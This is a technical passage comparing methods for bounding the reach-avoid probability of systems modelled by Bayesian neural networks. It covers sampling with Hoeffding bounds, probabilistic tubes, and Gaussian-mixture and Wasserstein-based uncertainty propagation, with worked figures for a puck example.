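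Formally, the theorem of Žikelić and colleagues already covers a BNN, because the weights can count as part of the random disturbance. Their verifier fails in practice because it divides the disturbance into intervals, which is impossible for hundreds of weights. The Lipschitz constant is less of a problem. Gaussian weights are unbounded, so no single constant covers them all, but the proof compares averages and so needs only the constant's average over the posterior.

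If the posterior is made of 500 sampled weight vectors, the outer integral is an average over those vectors. Linear bound propagation could give a linear lower bound on the inner integral for each vector, and the average of these 500 bounds is also linear in x. Its minimum over a region is easy to compute and is at least as high as the average of the 500 separate minima, because all 500 bounds are evaluated at the same state. Regions could also be larger than the cells of the table method, because both sides of the inequality vary with x. This looks feasible for the four-variable puck, but the number of regions would probably still limit the number of state variables.

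For a Gaussian posterior, weight boxes would give a valid bound if unexamined weights were assigned the lowest possible value of R, but the boxes would again have to contain nearly all of the posterior probability. Random sampling avoids the boxes but gives only a statistical guarantee. If R lies between 0 and 1, about ten million weight samples are enough to estimate its average to within 0.001 with an error probability of one in a billion, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample mean. An error of 0.001 per step adds up to 0.05 over fifty steps.

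BNN-DP, from Adams and colleagues, may be the most direct route because it bounds a BNN's expected output over a region of inputs. If R is a neural network, placing it after the dynamics network creates one larger BNN whose last layers have fixed weights. The noise only adds variance to the biases where the two networks meet. The double integral is then the expected output of this larger network.

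Network depth is the obstacle, because adding a second hidden layer made BNN-DP's bounds much looser. A dynamics network with one hidden layer followed by a certificate with one hidden layer already has two, and a neural policy would add more. A certificate that loses at most 0.001 per step needs far tighter bounds than BNN-DP gave for two layers.

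## Working forward from a given initial state

Certificates and tables of cells bound the success probability for many states at once, including states the system may never visit. A designer often needs to know only how likely a robot is to succeed from its current state. A calculation that follows the system forward from that state does not have to divide the whole state space into cells.

### Simulating trajectories

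The simplest forward method is to run the model. Each run draws weights and noise, follows the policy for up to N steps, and records whether the trajectory reached the goal safely. If M independent runs succeed with frequency $\hat p$ and the true probability is p, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|>\theta\big)\le 2e^{-2M\theta^2}.$$

Estimating the probability to within θ = 0.01 with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ takes about 72,500 runs, regardless of the state dimension or the number of weights. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues used this kind of sampling for single predictions in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019). The same method applies to trajectories if the definition of success is changed.

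With a horizon of 50 steps, 72,500 runs of the puck take 3.6 million passes through the network. The table method takes 1.5 billion passes, because it computes 1.5 million cell bounds with 250 weight boxes each and four passes per box. For a puck with 12 state variables, the number of runs stays the same and each pass takes about three times as much arithmetic, while the table grows to 2.9 × 10¹³ cells. The horizon N affects only the length of each run, so the computation grows linearly with N.

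Fewer runs are enough when the policy nearly always succeeds. If 1,375 runs all succeed, the true probability is at least 0.99 at the same confidence, because 0.99¹³⁷⁵ is just under 10⁻⁶. Cardelli and colleagues therefore update a confidence interval after each sample and stop sampling as soon as a tighter inequality allows.

The 500 trajectories that Wicker and colleagues simulated for each policy are enough to give a useful lower bound on its success probability. The learned policy for layout V1 succeeded in 78.9% of its trajectories. If the runs were independent and started from one fixed state, the policy's true success probability from that state is at least 0.67 at confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶.

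### From one state to a region

If each run starts from a random point in a region, the same 72,500 runs bound the average success probability over the region. By Markov's inequality, if the average failure probability is at most 0.01, at most a tenth of the region can have a failure probability above 0.1. These bounds hold in any dimension, but they do not rule out a small set of states that always fail.

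Extending a guarantee from simulated states to every state requires a bound on how much the success probability can differ between neighbouring states, and Gaussian noise provides one. If two states in the safe set have predicted next states at most d apart for every weight vector, their success probabilities differ by at most $\operatorname{erf}\big(d/(2\sqrt2\,\sigma)\big)$, so guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.1 requires d ≤ 0.25σ. If the network preserves distances, the number of starting points needed to cover a cube only one σ wide again grows exponentially with the number of state variables, from 256 with four to 14 billion with twelve.

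A small box of initial states can be certified with a number of runs that does not depend on n. Cardelli and colleagues sample a weight vector and then verify the resulting network for a whole set of inputs, so they use sampling only for the weights. The same idea would work for trajectories. A program could draw the weights and noise for one run, propagate bounds on the box through all N steps, and count a success only if the entire box reaches the target safely. The success rate then gives a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability for every state in the box. However, the enclosures tend to widen at every step unless the dynamics pull states together, and splitting the initial box to keep them narrow would again take exponentially many pieces.

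A related method validates one certificate for a whole region. In *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics*, Lefringhausen, Aziz Hanna and colleagues (2025) sample an unknown system's parameters from a posterior. They use some samples to construct a set that trajectories should never leave and the others to test it. If 1,375 independent test samples all pass, at most 1% of the posterior can violate the certificate, again at confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶. The result covers every state in the set and an unlimited horizon, but it assumes polynomial dynamics without process noise and parameters that stay fixed along a trajectory. For a BNN, each test would mean verifying the certificate for one sampled network over the whole region, which becomes harder with more state variables.

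### Is sampling enough?

The best argument for sampling is that a table bound is not certain either, because it holds only for the learned model and its approximate posterior. A one-in-a-million chance of statistical error adds little to that uncertainty, and model error can be much larger. When Wicker and colleagues varied the length of training, the briefly trained networks drifted visibly from the true trajectory within ten steps. Sampling also gives an estimate close to the model's true probability, whereas the table bound can be far too low. Sampling works for deep networks, any posterior that a program can sample from, and any policy, and it can keep one weight vector for a whole trajectory.

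If an unmodelled disturbance pushes the robot to a new state, a bound for the old starting state no longer helps, but a table of bounds for all states already has an entry for the new one. This advantage is small for a small network, because 72,500 new runs of the puck take only about 4 billion arithmetic operations, which a graphics card can do in well under a second. The advantage is larger when someone has to approve a whole operating region in advance. Showing that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁶ at the same confidence also takes more runs, 13.8 million without a failure.

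The backward recursion also compares actions in each cell, and the policies optimised this way did better in simulation than the learned ones. This is a good reason to use the table to find a policy, but a designer can still certify the finished policy by simulation. The designer should either use fresh runs or allow for the selection, because the policy that does best of many on the same runs does so partly by luck. Allowing for a choice among 1,000 policies raises the number of runs needed from 72,500 to 107,000.

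For a single initial state, sampling is better than tubes or propagated distributions unless even a tiny chance of statistical error is unacceptable. The other two methods remove that chance.

### Tubes around a predicted path

A tube is a sequence of sets, one per time step, that contains the trajectory with high probability. If every state in set $k$ leads to a state in set $k+1$ with probability at least $1-\delta_k$, then by the union bound, a trajectory that starts in the first set stays in the tube with probability at least $1-\sum_k\delta_k$. This is a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability if the tube avoids the unsafe region until one of its sets lies entirely inside the goal.

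Polymenakos and colleagues (2020) derived guarantees of this kind for Gaussian processes, whose prediction at any given state is Gaussian with a known mean and variance. A tube could use the same kind of formula for a BNN with Gaussian uncertainty only in its output weights, because that network's predictions are also Gaussian. Wicker and colleagues write that such results cannot be extended to BNNs, because BNN predictions are generally not Gaussian, but this claim is too strong for networks of that kind.

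Liu, Jafarpour and Chen study nonlinear systems with random disturbances in *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2024) and *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025). For additive Gaussian noise, a short calculation gives the size of a tube around the path that the system would follow without noise. Suppose one step increases the distance between two states by at most a factor L. By a standard concentration inequality, the state at step k lies within

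$$r_k=\sigma\sqrt{1+L^2+\dots+L^{2(k-1)}}\;\Big(\sqrt n+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\Big)$$

of the noise-free path with probability at least 1 − δ. The first square root describes how noise from earlier steps accumulates, and √n is roughly the length of a noise vector divided by σ. To cover all N steps, δ/N replaces δ. The table gives the radius at step 50 for a total failure probability of 0.01.

| L | 4 state variables | 12 state variables |
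| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 14σ | 17σ |
| 1.0 | 43σ | 54σ |
| 1.1 | 1,570σ | 1,940σ |

Going from four variables to twelve widens the tube by only 24%, and the dynamics affect its width far more. If L is below 1, the radius levels off, so a long horizon adds little to it. At L = 1 the radius grows as the square root of the number of steps, and above 1 it grows exponentially. A frictionless point mass with the puck's time step of 0.35 has L = 1.19, because a difference in velocity becomes a difference in position. Measuring velocity and position on different scales can bring L close to 1, and a stabilising controller can bring it below 1.

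Tubes can also cover a small region of initial states with little extra computation. If the initial states fill a ball of radius ρ, adding $L^k\rho$ to the tube's radius at step k covers all of them, in any dimension. The main weakness is that a tube follows one path. If some trajectories pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a single tube has to contain both routes and the obstacle between them.

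For a BNN with fresh weights at each step, the weights add a disturbance whose size depends on the state. Let L now apply to the average prediction, let τ² be an upper limit on the total variance that the weights cause in one prediction, and let $D_k$ be the mean squared distance from the path of average predictions. Then

$$D_{k+1}\le L^2D_k+n\sigma^2+\tau^2 .$$

This approach needs no weight boxes, but using Chebyshev's inequality to turn a mean square into a probability gives a very loose bound. For the four-variable case with 50 steps, the tube would be 23 times as wide as in the table even if τ were 0. A narrower tube would require bounds on how often the weights cause large errors.

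### Propagating the whole distribution

One path is not enough to describe a distribution that splits into several groups. *Uncertainty Propagation in Stochastic Systems via Mixture Models with Error Quantification* (Figueiredo, Patane and colleagues, 2024) approximates the distribution of the state at each step by a mixture. The method divides the part of the state space that holds nearly all the probability into regions and replaces the states in each region with one representative point. With additive Gaussian noise, each representative contributes one Gaussian to the next step's distribution, weighted by the probability of its region.

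They measure the error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let $\hat P_{t-1}(X_i)$ be the approximate probability of region $X_i$ and $x_i$ its representative. For noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the error satisfies

$$\mathrm{TV}_t\le \mathrm{TV}_{t-1}+\sum_i \hat P_{t-1}(X_i)\max_{x\in X_i}\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\lVert f(x)-f(x_i)\rVert}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right).$$

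The old error carries over in full, and each step adds a new one. The algorithm therefore splits the regions that contribute most.

| System | Variables | Steps | Final error, adaptive regions | Final error, uniform grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, two starting clusters | 2 | 10 | 0.061 | 0.092 |
| Unstable polynomial | 2 | 7 | 0.099 | 0.179 |
| Linear, uniform noise | 2 | 5 | 0.041 | 0.048 |
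| Car with constant speed | 3 | 5 | 0.198 | 1.00 |

At the car's average rate of 0.04 per step, the error bound would reach 1 after 25 steps. Adding Gaussians to the mixture reduces the error, but slowly. For one step of the polynomial system with noise variance 0.001, five refinements cut the error from 0.471 to 0.020 and raised the number of Gaussians from 127 to 127,220. Each refinement roughly halved the error and quadrupled the number of Gaussians. The algorithm cuts a region in half along every axis, so the number grows by a factor of 16 per refinement for four state variables and 4,096 for twelve.

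Figueiredo and colleagues apply the bounds to the probability of being in an unsafe region at a given time. At step 6 of the system with two clusters, the simulated probability is 38.0% and the upper bound is 42.1%. This is useful for one step, but a reach-avoid guarantee concerns the whole trajectory, and the ten upper bounds add up to 115%, so their sum does not give a meaningful bound on the probability of ever being in the unsafe region.

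A small change would avoid most of this loss. The program could treat the goal and the unsafe region as two final states that a trajectory never leaves, and cut its regions along the boundaries of both. The error recursion still holds, and the error at the last step applies directly to the reach-avoid probability. For the two-cluster system, that error would probably be close to 0.061.

### Errors that do not accumulate

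Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, measure error by how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Their experiments use the 2-Wasserstein distance, the smallest possible root-mean-square length of these moves. If ε is the error from replacing the current distribution by finitely many points, the simplest form of the bound is

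$$\theta_{t+1}\le L(\theta_t+\epsilon).$$

For L < 1 the error settles at no more than $L\epsilon/(1-L)$. With L = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.04 for any horizon. The full method uses local limits on how quickly the dynamics change. For the mountain car, a standard benchmark in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, this reduces the error bound at step 50 from 10¹⁴ to 3.18.

This method replaces the joint distribution of state and noise with points, which takes much more computation when both have several dimensions. *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* (Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti, 2025) avoids this by keeping the noise as a Gaussian mixture. It also allows the initial and noise distributions to be uncertain, which adds to the error.

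| System | Method | Steps | Proven error | Simulated error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network layer, 3 variables | points | 50 | 0.160 | 0.010 |
| Mountain car, 2 variables | points | 50 | 3.18 | 0.068 |
| Water tanks, 4 variables | points | 50 | 0.479 | 0.077 |
| Pendulum network, 2 variables | Gaussian mixtures | 20 | 0.355 | not stated |
| Water tanks, 4 variables | Gaussian mixtures | 20 | 0.325 | not stated |

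The 2025 work with points also includes a ten-dimensional network layer, but only for a single propagation.

A small Wasserstein distance does not by itself guarantee similar probabilities. A cluster of states just outside an obstacle is very close to one just inside it, yet the collision probabilities are 0 and 1. Noise blurs such edges. Prattis, Laurenti and Dabiri (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Mixture Uncertainty Propagation*, prove a conversion for regions with one flat boundary. If the Wasserstein error is at most β and the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the probabilities differ by at most

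$$\sqrt{\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\beta/\sigma}.$$

To keep the difference below 0.1, β must be below about 0.0125σ. The largest noise standard deviation in the water-tank model is 0.1, so the error would have to be about 0.001, but the proven error is 0.325. The formula gives a value above 1 for both the tanks and the pendulum network, so neither result yields a useful probability this way. In one comparison for the tanks, cutting the assumed uncertainty about the noise tenfold reduced the error only from 0.393 to 0.358, so that uncertainty explains only a little of the gap.

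Another conversion is to enlarge the obstacle by a margin r, which gives an error of at most $(\beta/r)^2$. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the margin has to be ten times β. For the tanks, that is 3.25, which is larger than their average starting levels of 0.5 to 2.5.

Prattis and colleagues use the mixtures to choose control actions, with two and three state variables and horizons of 10 and 15 steps. They represent each distribution by only three points before adding noise, which is fast enough for repeated optimisation. Their guarantee requires sufficiently many components, and it covers only the actions planned at one moment, not the repeated replanning in the experiments. In one test the controller violated a constraint it was supposed to meet with probability 0.99 at each step. They name the state dimension as the limiting factor, because the grids of points grow exponentially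 with it.

### Applying the error bounds to a BNN

The benchmarks in these four papers include neural networks but no BNN. The total-variation theorem still covers a BNN whose weights are resampled at each step, since it allows any random disturbance for which the next state has a probability density. With 500 sampled weight vectors, each representative point would lead to 500 Gaussians, and the new error in each region would be at most the average of the errors for those Gaussians. This avoids weight boxes but makes the mixture 500 times as large.

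The two methods for additive noise do not directly cover weights that are redrawn at every step, because the uncertainty from the weights depends on the state. They do fit each sampled network, so if one weight vector persists for a whole trajectory, a program could propagate the 500 networks separately and average the resulting probabilities. The point-based method allows more general disturbances, but for a Gaussian posterior it would have to represent the distribution of all 554 weights by points. Figueiredo and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work that approximates the output of a stochastic neural network by a Gaussian mixture with a Wasserstein bound, and this approximation could replace that step.

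For the puck over fifty steps, the error per step would again have to be about 0.001. The polynomial system has half as many variables. With the same noise variance as in the refinement test, its error was still 0.020 after one step with 127,220 Gaussians.
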